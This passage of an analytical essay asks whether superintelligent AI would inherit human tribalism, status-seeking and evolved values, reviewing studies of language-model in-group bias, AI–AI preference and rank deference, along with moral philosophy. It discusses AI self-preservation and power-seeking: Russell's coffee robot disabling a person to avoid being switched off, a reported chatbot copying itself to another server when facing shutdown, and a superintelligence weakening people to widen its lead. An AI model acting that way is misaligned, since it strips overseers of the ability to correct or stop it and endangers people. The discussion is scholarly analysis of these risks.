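If there were several superintelligences, each might favour those that shared its code or goals because it could predict them better. Suppose a joint project earns a system 10 units if its partner keeps its word and loses it 20 if the partner cheats. The system is 99 per cent sure that a partner running the same code will keep its word, but only 70 per cent sure that a stranger will. Its expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 units with the familiar partner and 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit with the stranger. A system that cared only about units would always choose the familiar partner, which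 would look like tribalism to the stranger.

Predictability alone is not enough for an alliance. Salib's metal-bending AI and its exact copy could predict each other perfectly, yet they would still be rivals. Shared code helps systems form an alliance only if their goals allow both to gain.

This kind of alliance is instrumental, whereas loyalty such as Ruth's is terminal. One could tell them apart by making an outsider equally reliable. Suppose the stranger opens its code to inspection, so that the system is now 99 per cent sure of it too, and offers terms that raise the gain from 10 units to 15. The project with the stranger is now worth 14.65 units. An instrumental ally will switch. A system that stays with its own kind gives up 4.95 units, so its loyalty is worth at least that much to it.

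Another test would be whether a system helps a member of its group that is no longer useful, such as a damaged copy that can never return a favour, when no other system would learn whether it had helped. An instrumental ally would have no reason to help, but a loyal one would. The test would also need an equally damaged stranger, since a generally kind system would help both. Running the test on a superintelligence might be difficult, because a system that suspected someone was watching could help the copy to protect its reputation.

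Tajfel's boys may have been acting somewhat like allies. Each knew that the others were deciding how much money he would get, so he might have favoured his own group in the hope that its members would favour him. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993) by giving some participants a fixed payment, whatever the others chose. Those participants did not favour their own group.

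A self-improving system would have good reason to keep alliances only while they were useful. It would stay loyal to allies that were no longer useful only if it already valued them for their own sake. Training could instill that kind of loyalty if developers rewarded AI systems for succeeding in teams. The systems might then come to value their teammates for their own sake, much as people came to value sweetness.

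### "We are" and "they are"

Current language models show some outward signs of tribalism. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are" from each of 77 models. They used another program to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

Of the 56 models that completed the bare phrases, 52 wrote more favourably about "we" and 50 wrote more negatively about "they". Overall, the odds that a sentence was positive were 93 per cent higher for "we", and the odds that it was negative were 115 per cent higher for "they". If 30 per cent of the "they" sentences were positive, for example, about 45 per cent of the "we" sentences would be. In text that people had written on the web, the odds were 68 and 70 per cent higher, respectively.

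The training text had a large effect. When Hu and colleagues trained some of the models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, the two figures for these models rose from 86 and 83 per cent to 361 and 550 per cent. When they repeated this with one small model after removing the posts that praised "us" or criticised "them", the biases stayed roughly at or below their original level. Models fine-tuned on people's preferences were less biased. Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones, and were very slightly more negative about "they".

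These results support the view that models absorb human patterns from text, but they provide little evidence about whether models are loyal to a group. A model that completes "We are" is predicting what some writer would say, so "we" refers to the writer's group, not the model's. Many such writers are companies praising themselves on their own websites.

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to group-driven belief. They gave a model a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and a multiple-choice question. The model then saw answers from two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona, before giving its final answer.

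When both of the other agents were wrong, the models usually adopted the similar agent's answer more often than the dissimilar agent's. On a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o's gap was 4.3 percentage points when the two personas differed only slightly in their similarity to its own, and 20.8 points when they differed most. In the latter case, GPT-4o was right 87 per cent of the time when the similar agent had the correct answer, but 58 per cent when the dissimilar agent did. Hiding the other agents' personas nearly eliminated the gap, and telling the model to judge answers only on their merits reduced it.

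Lei and colleagues conclude that the models favor their own group over the truth. But in their sample prompt, the agent similar to the software engineer is a data scientist who stresses systematic problem-solving, while the dissimilar one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. The data scientist is more likely to be right on many exam questions, so a model that trusted her more might be responding to expertise. Hiding the personas would remove the signs of expertise along with those of group membership. Expertise could also explain why the gap was larger in subjects where GPT-4o was weaker, since a model that is unsure of an answer has more reason to consider who is likely to know it. A better test would use two agents with the same qualifications, only one of whom shared the model's home town and hobbies.

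### A taste for machine prose

If AI systems formed a tribe, they might favour one another over people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they paired a description written by a person with one written by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Human research assistants did a similar task without knowing who had written each description.

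| Item and writer | Models choosing the machine-written version | People choosing the machine-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people matters because the machine-written descriptions might simply have been better. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reply to Yu et al* that they count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds the human one. By that measure, the bias is large for products, smaller for papers and doubtful for films. Only 13 people took part, so the human figures are rough.

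The models could have made these choices without any sense of belonging to a group. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the models may just be responding to a familiar style, which makes the product seem better. Their judgments would still be inaccurate, since a well-written description doesn't improve the product, and people who write their own descriptions would still be at a disadvantage.

If the preference were a form of loyalty, one might expect a model to favour its own writing most. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this using the original data. After adjusting for how appealing each model's descriptions were and how strongly each model favoured machine-written text in general, it found that models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6 points. The analysis would almost certainly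 have detected an effect of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. The result also covers only models released by 2024. Other studies that Żatuchin reviews found that models rated answers from their own model family roughly 3 to 12 points higher, even when the answers were not their own. This is closer to favouring kin, although models trained in similar ways may also share a style.

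### Sixty-four pupils

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Tajfel's experiment on language models. Unlike in the experiments on style, they told the models which group they belonged to. They set up 64 agents, which ran on the small model GPT-4o mini and played pupils at the same school, and divided them at random into two equal groups. Each agent shared out points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a grid. The options in one grid included 18 points for a member of the agent's own group and 6 for a member of the other, or 12 for each.

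When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose columns near the middle. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents' choices shifted in favor of their own group's member. The difference was statistically significant in all three grids, which varied in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

The researchers then put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The favouritism disappeared, and choices between an agent and a human moved back to the middle, no longer differing significantly from choices between two members of the same group. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned from human text to divide the world into "us" and "them", but also learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which overrides the habit.

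If AI systems were naturally loyal to each other against humanity, one would expect the opposite. But this result comes from one small model in a role-play about school. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the agents treated humans exactly as well as one another, and a norm added by fine-tuning might not hold in unfamiliar situations.

The grids also cannot be used to tell favouritism from hostility. Between the middle column and the most partisan one, every gain for an agent's own group comes with a loss for the other group, so either motive would lead an agent to choose the partisan end. Tajfel's grid, in which payments range from 7 for the agent's own side and 1 for the outsider to 19 and 25, would have distinguished the two motives better, because an agent has to give its own side less in order to hurt the outsider.

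The choices also do not show whether the agents were loyal to their group. Their instructions stated that they would receive no points for the choice itself, but that their final outcome would depend on how others allocated points to them. An agent could therefore have favoured its group in the hope of getting the same treatment in return. Researchers could check this as Karp and colleagues did, by promising each agent a fixed number of points whatever the others chose. If the favouritism persisted, the agents might be loyal, or they might be imitating the boys in Tajfel's experiment, which their training text probably described many times. The researchers would also need a task unlike Tajfel's to rule out imitation.

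## Status competition

People compete for status within their groups. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) defines status as a position in a social hierarchy that results from other people's esteem, honour and respect. For example, a surgeon has high status in a hospital if her colleagues ask for her opinion first and defer to her when they disagree.

### Dominance and prestige

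The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001) that people gain status through dominance, which is deference won by threat, or prestige, which is deference freely given to someone with skill or knowledge. In a fishing village, a violent man may get the best mooring because nobody dares to take it. An old woman who can read the weather may get a good one because younger people want her to stay and teach them. They keep their distance from the man and avoid his eye, but they seek out the woman and watch what she does.

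Many animals have dominance hierarchies, but Henrich and Gil-White think prestige became important in humans because we learn so much from one another. Learners can't easily take a skill by force, so they offer experts favours and respect in return for the chance to watch. Selection could then favour a desire for prestige, since experts who attracted admirers received these benefits.

A machine might have no urge to intimidate anybody and still want people to admire it, so an argument that it would not seek dominance does not settle whether it would seek prestige.

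### Towers

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others have. The economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), compared competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

In a simple model, an agent's utility is its own holding minus the average holding of the others. Suppose two families in a medieval Italian town each care only about how much taller its tower is than the other's. If the towers are *a* and *b* metres high, the first family's utility is *a* − *b* and the second's is *b* − *a*, which always add up to zero. The total is also zero with more families, because each extra metre raises its owner's utility by one and lowers the others' combined utility by one.

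Building is expensive, though. Suppose that each family can add ten metres at a price of 4 units of utility.

| Who builds | First family's result | Second family's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 6 | −10 |
| Only the second | −10 | 6 |
| Both | −4 | −4 |

The first family gains 6 units by building, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second family, so both build, and each ends up 4 units worse off than if neither had. Two superintelligences with these utilities would foresee the waste and could avoid it by signing an enforceable treaty against building. They would still want to outrank each other, and the treaty would also have to forbid sabotage, because lowering the other tower by ten metres benefits a family as much as raising its own by ten. Tajfel's boys tended to show a similar preference for relative position when they gave their own group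 less money in order to put it further ahead.

Most people also care how much they have in absolute terms. In *Is More Always Better?*, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Their choice is coherent if they care about their position relative to others, though it looks like a mistake to an observer who counts only their own money.

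### Horns, eagles and orangutans

Steven Pinker argues that the wish to dominate comes from our evolutionary history and has no necessary connection with intelligence. In an excerpt from his book *Enlightenment Now*, published in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he compares the fear of a robot takeover to the fear that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they already fly better than eagles. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Humans have both intelligence and the wish to dominate because natural selection produced both. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that stories of murderous AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence itself. He attributes despots to natural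 selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador also argue that intelligence does not in itself create a desire for dominance. They compare it to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. Our ancestors were violent social primates who used intelligence to gain rank, so we tend to assume that intelligent beings will seek rank. Zador and LeCun suggest that we might think differently if we had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate, but they are not thought to be more intelligent than females. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

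Female elephants are intelligent and don't try to dominate others, which is enough to establish Zador and LeCun's main point that intelligence can exist without the wish to dominate. A few species are weak evidence for a general law, however, and their remark that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest is only an impression.

If goals are independent of intelligence, a superintelligence could desire rank as easily as anything else. Zador and LeCun argue that it would not, because the desire is a product of evolution and machines did not evolve. But a machine could also learn the desire from human text or acquire it through selection among AI systems.

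### Russell's coffee robot

Other critics accept that a machine might have no inborn urge to dominate, but think it could seek power anyway. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as money, energy and their own continued operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun and Zador in a Facebook exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

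Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. He describes its situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices with uncertain results. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and that there is a 1 per cent chance of a person switching the robot off on the way. Leaving her alone has an expected value of 0.99. The robot can raise this to 1 by first pressing a button that disables her, so it presses the button. It would do the same for any chance above zero. Russell stresses that the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

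LeCun replied that the robot's concern for its own survival would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or incompetent enough to leave no way of adding more later. He said that if these measures failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one designed to defeat it. In the example, a penalty of 10 for disabling a person would reduce the value of pressing the button from 1 to −9.

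Zador questioned whether disabling people would be the best plan even without a penalty, since others might retaliate or build robots to protect humans. If pressing the button brought a 5 per cent chance that someone would stop the robot, it could expect a reward of only 0.95 and would do better to leave the person alone. He added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

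All three calculations are correct, and they differ only in what they assume about penalties and risks. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that the participants never noticed they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy for an AI system, or that a system will learn to seek it. The coffee robot example shows that a machine can have a reason to disable people without any instinct for domination, but it doesn't show how often real machines will have such a reason.

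Russell thought LeCun had supplied evidence of how easily designers choose bad goals. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, had mentioned that the company no longer maximised clicks on its site. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong goal, but that it had still built a system around clicks that billions of people used.

LeCun also claimed that subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in goals do. Otherwise, he argued, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. One answer is that an orangutan living alone would gain little from dominating others, so it has no such subgoal. Subgoals can also be strong. People aren't born wanting banknotes, yet they will work for forty years to get them. If the robot is certain to deliver the coffee if it stays on, and certain to fail otherwise, staying on is worth exactly as much to it as delivering the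 coffee.

### More, or more than others

The instrumental argument implies that a machine would have a motive to acquire resources and protect itself, but not that it would want rank. Suppose the coffee robot learns that another robot, in a distant city, has received twice as much computing power. If this doesn't affect the coffee, the first robot is no worse off, whereas a robot with the tower-builders' utility function would be. The coffee robot would also accept the lowest rank in the office if people were less likely to switch off a humble machine.

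Relative position can still matter as a means to an end when agents compete for the same thing. If two machines bid for the only data centre on sale, the one with more money gets it, so each has a reason to be richer than the other. A second data centre would serve each machine's goals just as well as winning the bid, but an agent that wanted to own more than its rival would gain nothing if both bought one.

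People readily confuse wanting to survive for its own sake with wanting to survive in order to achieve a goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it a company email saying it was about to be shut down because the company no longer shared this goal. The email also spelled out how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine's writer asked whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton gave the argument from subgoals, which is that a system needs to keep running to achieve its goals. But by that argument, a chatbot that copied itself to promote renewable energy would have no reason to do so once another system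 had taken over the job. Most people would want to go on living even if someone else could do their work.

### Whether a status motive would last

A self-improving machine that sought status only as a means would stop seeking it when doing so was no longer worthwhile. Suppose a machine translates contracts for money and spends 5 units a year on entering competitions. Clients cannot judge translations themselves, so they hire the winner, and first place brings in work worth 8 units, for a net gain of 3 units a year. If a cheap and reliable test of translations becomes available, clients no longer need rankings, and first place brings in only 1 unit. That is less than the machine spends on competing, so it will stop entering.

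Another machine might enter the same competitions because it places 10 units of value on being first for its own sake. It too makes less money once the test is available, but it still gets 11 units of value from winning for the 5 it spends. Its preferences are coherent, and it would protect them as the chess machine protected its liking for the gambit. Self-improvement would instead remove its mistakes about status, such as spending a fortune to impress judges who don't notice.

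Much would then depend on the exact form of the value. A superintelligence that wanted only to be cleverer than every human would already have what it wanted. It might live peacefully with people, although it would have a reason to stop anyone from building a rival, and perhaps to avoid building a successor that it regarded as someone else. One that wanted the widest possible lead would never be satisfied. Making people less capable would widen its lead as much as improving itself by the same amount, and might be easier.

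### What would go with it

A violinist who deleted her desire for status would no longer mind when a rival got the better solo, and she would stop checking reviews. She might also find that applause from musicians she admires meant nothing to her. Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. The violinist could keep the second desire and still take satisfaction in playing well. But by the values she held before the change, recognition from people whose judgement she respects may be part of what makes her life good, and knowing privately that she plays well would not replace it.

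A musician who stopped caring about status might play worse. If she had practised six hours a day partly to be the best in her orchestra, she might now practise for three. But if she loved the music enough, she might practise just as much and take more risks on stage, since a bad review could no longer hurt her. A superintelligence would not need rivalry to work hard, because any goal that required excellence would give it a reason to excel.

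Rivalry can also benefit people outside the contest. When two chemists race to be first with a vaccine, one's gain in rank may be the other's loss, but patients get the vaccine sooner. However, the race also gives both chemists a reason to hide their results. Machines that cared about the patients could work urgently and still share their results.

Prestige also helps people decide whom to learn from. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, retell Henrich's example of Amazonian peoples who eat bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. These peoples remove the poison in many steps, some of which seem useless. A cook who skipped one might feel fine for years before chronic poisoning set in, so she can't safely improve the recipe by trial and error and does better to copy a respected cook exactly.

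A superintelligence could analyse the root chemically, so it would have less use for this heuristic, but it would still need something like it for questions whose answers take decades to appear. However, to choose good teachers, a mind only needs to give prestige to others, which it can do without wanting any for itself. In Henrich and Gil-White's account, giving prestige and wanting it are connected because learners give their teachers respect in return for being taught. If the violinist no longer cared about respect, her pupils might have to offer her something else.

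### Approval as a trained motive

Fine-tuning on people's ratings rewards a model for winning approval, so it might seem likely to produce a desire for prestige. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social motives, has proposed that people have an inborn "approval reward", which makes it rewarding to think that someone they respect would approve of them, even if nobody is watching. For example, a boy who tidies his room can feel proud just by imagining his mother's reaction. Byrnes believes this reward makes people follow norms in private, and also makes them seek status, since they especially enjoy being admired by people they admire.

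Ratings, by contrast, apply to a finished answer, and nothing in the procedure specifically rewards the model for imagining an approving rater. Byrnes expects AI agents trained by reinforcement learning to lack the human approval reward unless designers build it in.

A model might come to value approval for its own sake. It might instead learn to value the accuracy that earned good ratings, or pick up a habit of flattery with no goal behind it. The sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues studied could come from a desire for approval or from habit, so we cannot infer from it which one the model has.

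Even a real desire for approval is different from a desire for rank. A teacher can praise every pupil, so praising one need not mean praising another less. Approval depends on rank when it is scarce, for example when users try several models and keep one.

Some training methods score answers against one another. In group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, a model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8, their adjusted scores begin as −3, −1, 1 and 3. This resembles the tower-builders' utility function, and the adjusted scores always add up to zero. But the same model writes all the answers, and it cannot see the others or make them worse while writing each one. Subtracting the average mainly makes training steadier, and it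 gives the model no obvious reason to care about outranking anyone.

A direct test would let a model choose between two outcomes. In the first, it and another model both get a rating of 9 out of 10. In the second, it gets 8 and the other model gets 3. A model that wanted approval would choose the first, and one that cared enough about rank would choose the second. Researchers would have to ensure that the ratings had no further consequences, since a model that expected developers to keep only the higher-rated model would have an instrumental reason to choose the second.

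### Junior and senior copies

Barkett adapted a 1972 experiment to study how language models respond to rank. In the original, the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues paired enlisted men from the US Air Force, misled them about their partners' ranks, and had them judge whether patterns contained more black or white. Men who thought their partner outranked them changed their answers more readily, although rank was irrelevant to the task.

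In Barkett's version, two models read the same film review and rated how positive it was on a scale from 0 to 1. They then learned each other's supposed background, saw both ratings and gave a final one. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Each condition had about 500 trials. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, and others were GPT-4.1 nano and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

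| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Senior, junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Senior, junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Junior, senior | 77% | 74% |

The labels made identical copies behave differently, but they seem to have worked as instructions. In a pilot study, Barkett gave the models only credentials and descriptions of their expertise, and the gap between partners was 6 percentage points, too small to be statistically significant. The large gap appeared after he called one model the team leader and the other a trainee, and stated whose judgement took precedence. Barkett suggests that the models were following a rule about how to weigh the two ratings and had little of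 the human sensitivity to rank.

He also concludes that real differences in ability outweighed the labels, because GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred about three-quarters of the time whatever its rank. This is doubtful, because when ranks were equal the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one. If ability drove deference, the stronger model should have deferred less. The prompts also didn't tell either model which model its partner was. A simpler explanation is that two different models disagree more often than two copies of the same model. A model that starts with the same rating as its partner cannot move towards it, so pairs that agree less will appear to defer more. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have been worse at following instructions about rank. The senior label did affect the stronger model, which deferred half as often with the label as without it.

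Both models were small or old by 2026, and rating film reviews is a narrow task. More importantly, deferring to a superior is different from wanting to be one, and no model in the experiment had a chance to gain rank or give anything up for it.

### Handbags and first dates

Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, studied something closer to status-seeking. They used the language model Gemma 3 27B to simulate 50 residents of Los Angeles, each with a personal history and some money. Over five simulated days, the agents could buy food, gadgets, clothes and accessories, from street tacos to Rolex watches. In one condition, each agent also went on a first date every day. It saw one thing its partner was wearing, talked with the partner for 80 turns and remembered the date when it next went shopping.

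Status goods made up 35 per cent of purchases when the agents went on dates and 21 per cent when they did not. The model's training text might have linked Rolex watches with prestige, so Cross and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented brands. The shares were 29 and 18 per cent. In the original market, the agents also bought more of one collectible doll, the Labubu, as its price rose. To test whether high prices were creating the demand, the researchers prevented sellers from raising prices. The share of status goods rose to 48 per cent, which suggests that the demand did not depend on high prices.

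The agents may have been conforming more than competing. An agent that buys a handbag because its date had one is trying to match others, not to have more than they do, as a positional agent would. The researchers did not test whether an agent would pay to stop someone else from owning the same bag. The dates also worked as advertisements, drawing attention to clothes and accessories but never to tacos. Showing the agents the same items in a shop window, with no people involved, would have helped separate the two effects.

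The simulation is also poor evidence about the model's own preferences. Before acting, each agent had to answer what kind of person it was and what a person like that would do in its situation. Cross and colleagues present the results as a theory of human behaviour, in which people learn what is appropriate by watching others. Another of their experiments shows how much the agents' choices depended on the characters they were given. The same model played agents with personal histories from Kerala, in southern India, and agents from Los Angeles, all of whom ordered coffee. The Kerala agents overwhelmingly chose cow's milk, while the Los Angeles agents leaned towards oat milk or black coffee.

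## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a value

One argument for the moral claim is an evolutionary debunking argument, which holds that a belief or value loses its support once natural selection explains why we hold it. Humans favour themselves, their children and their own groups because ancestors who did so left more descendants. A clear-sighted machine, the argument goes, would notice this and stop taking such favouritism seriously.

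### The argument in premises

1. Natural selection explains why we hold a certain value.
2. Selection would have given us that value whether or not it was correct.
3. Our holding the value is therefore no evidence that it is correct.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, because every belief has some cause and most causes do not discredit the belief. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if that were true, readers could still examine the reasons Marx gave. But a doting mother's admiration for her son is no evidence of his merits, because she would admire him whatever he did.

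Selection does not discredit every belief that it helped to produce. Ancestors who could not see a leopard in front of them would have left few children, so selection favoured mostly accurate eyesight. It is much harder to see how the truth about what matters could have affected how many children they left. This doubt about our values depends little on the details of the evolutionary story. Kahane points out that if a value spread by chance and not because it was useful, its origin would be even more like a coin toss.

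The argument from evolutionary origins can show at most that someone lacks justification for a belief, not that the belief is false, since even a guess can be correct. The argument is strongest when someone has no further reasons to give and relies on intuition alone, as when they say that pain is simply bad or that parents simply owe more to their own children.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses evolution to argue against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. She begins with widespread judgements, such as the belief that we should protect our own lives, help our children before strangers and return favours. A creature that took kinship as a reason to attack would soon have no descendants. If we had evolved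 like lions, men might feel called on to kill another man's infants, and the mothers might not hold it against them. She thinks selection shaped our moral opinions indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies to feel that something calls for a response.

Realists must then say whether this influence had anything to do with the truth about value. If they say it did not, Street argues, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our values would probably be mistaken.

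If realists instead say that our ancestors flourished because they could perceive what was truly valuable, Street replies that there is a simpler explanation. A Venus flytrap closes on an insect without perceiving any truth about what it ought to do. Similarly, a parent's feeling that a hungry child should be fed links a circumstance to a useful response. Parents who had this feeling raised more children, and we can explain that without appealing to independent moral facts.

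Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But we can assess a value only by relying on other values, and if they all came from the same unreliable source, reflection gives us no reliable way to correct them. A superintelligence that began with our values could reflect on them much faster, but it would still be relying on values from that source.

Street rejects realism rather than conclude that our values are mistaken, a result she finds incredible. If what is valuable ultimately depends on what we value, there is no independent truth about value that selection could have led us away from. Realists have defended both sides of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the idea that our ancestors detected moral facts is less implausible than most people assume. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that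 realists can safely accept one side of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true, and the other side if it is false.

### Sparing benevolence

Street's argument threatens kindness as much as selfishness, so it gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to keep the first and lose the second. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) make a more selective argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. Henry Sidgwick could find no way to choose between universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's, and rational egoism, on which a person has reason to promote only her own good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution settles the matter in favour of benevolence, because selection explains why we put ourselves and our relatives first but would not favour equal concern for strangers.

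People must therefore have arrived at universal benevolence in some other way, and the two philosophers credit reason. Reasoning helped our ancestors survive, but a mind that can reason can also do so about questions unrelated to survival, such as whether there is a largest prime number. They also point out that thinkers in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions reached principles of benevolence. If they are right, a machine that reasoned well enough might discard self-interest and tribalism but remain benevolent, as the moral claim predicts.

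The philosopher Crisp (2025), in a paper also titled *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that the evolutionary argument discredits egoism but not benevolence. He argues that selection favours a mixture of concern for oneself and one's relatives, so it would not produce pure egoism either. In a reply, Singer and de Lazari-Radek remain unconvinced that egoism and benevolence are equally far from what selection favours. Crisp also objects that the principles of benevolence in the religious traditions mostly depend on roles and reciprocity, and that the same traditions usually permit some self-love.

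He adds, on the egoist's behalf, that arithmetic was useful to our ancestors too, and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason. This comparison helps the egoist less than it seems to, because correct arithmetic was useful because it was correct. Someone who saw seven wolves enter a wood, then five more, and expected ten would be in danger because he was wrong. The egoist would have to show that selfishness, too, was useful because it was correct.

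Crisp has nevertheless become more doubtful about self-interest, for a reason that has little to do with evolution. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants throw away happiness for no reason, and another whose inhabitants are entirely unselfish. The people on the first planet seem to him more clearly irrational. Anyone who shares this reaction has some reason to favor impartiality that does not depend on how the competing views arose.

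### A mother's love

Parental love is a good test case, because its evolutionary explanation is about as secure as such explanations get and few people would want to lose it. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. A mother and her child have a relatedness of one half. If helping him lowers her fitness by 2 units and raises his by 5, selection favours helping, because 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than 2. Her relatedness to a stranger's child is zero, so no benefit to that child is large enough. The result does not depend on whether her child really matters more than the stranger's.

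If the mother learns all this, what she should give up depends on which part of her attitude is in question. She may believe that her son is unusually musical. If she believes it only because he is hers, she should ask his teacher whether he is.

She may also believe that she owes him more than she owes an equally needy stranger. Sidgwick thought this was "certainly not" self-evident. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite him with approval, though they allow that the belief might have some justification besides the strength of our feelings. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality. He accepts that a strong feeling is not enough to justify the belief, but says it is not enough to justify universal benevolence either.

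A mother's love for her son is not a belief, so it is less clear what a debunking argument could do to it. Derek Parfit, discussing our attitudes to past and future pain, held that an evolutionary explanation is neutral about whether an attitude is justified. It only prevents us from arguing that the attitude must be justified because everybody has it. Kahane thinks this is too weak, since the explanation can also undermine the belief that the attitude is justified if only intuition supports that belief. But the mother could stop believing that her love is justified and go on loving her son. If she then learned that the hospital had given her the wrong baby eight years earlier, caring for him would not help spread her genes under Hamilton's rule, yet she would probably still love him.

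Kahane also points out that people who use these arguments assume, usually without saying so, that there is an independent truth about value. If there is none, it makes no sense to object that selection failed to track it. A mother who thinks that things matter to her because she cares about them has no reason to worry that selection got the facts wrong. A superintelligence that took this view of its own values could read the debunking arguments without finding any reason to change them.

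### Suffering and blades of grass

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claim that universal benevolence has no evolutionary explanation, but argues that this does not protect the principle from evolutionary debunking. The principle requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it does not specify what that good consists of. For that we need further beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad. That belief is among the easiest to explain by natural selection, because creatures that enjoyed injury would have left very few descendants.

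De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore face a dilemma of their own. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a mother's partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, leaving no basis for saying what benevolence should promote. If they can defend the belief about suffering despite its evolutionary origin, then that kind of origin is not enough to discredit partiality.

They had anticipated part of this worry, and replied that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, none gains an advantage over the others. Kahane answers with the example of a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they believe in his greatness only because somebody brainwashed them. The members should stop believing that he is great rather than resume their disagreement on equal terms.

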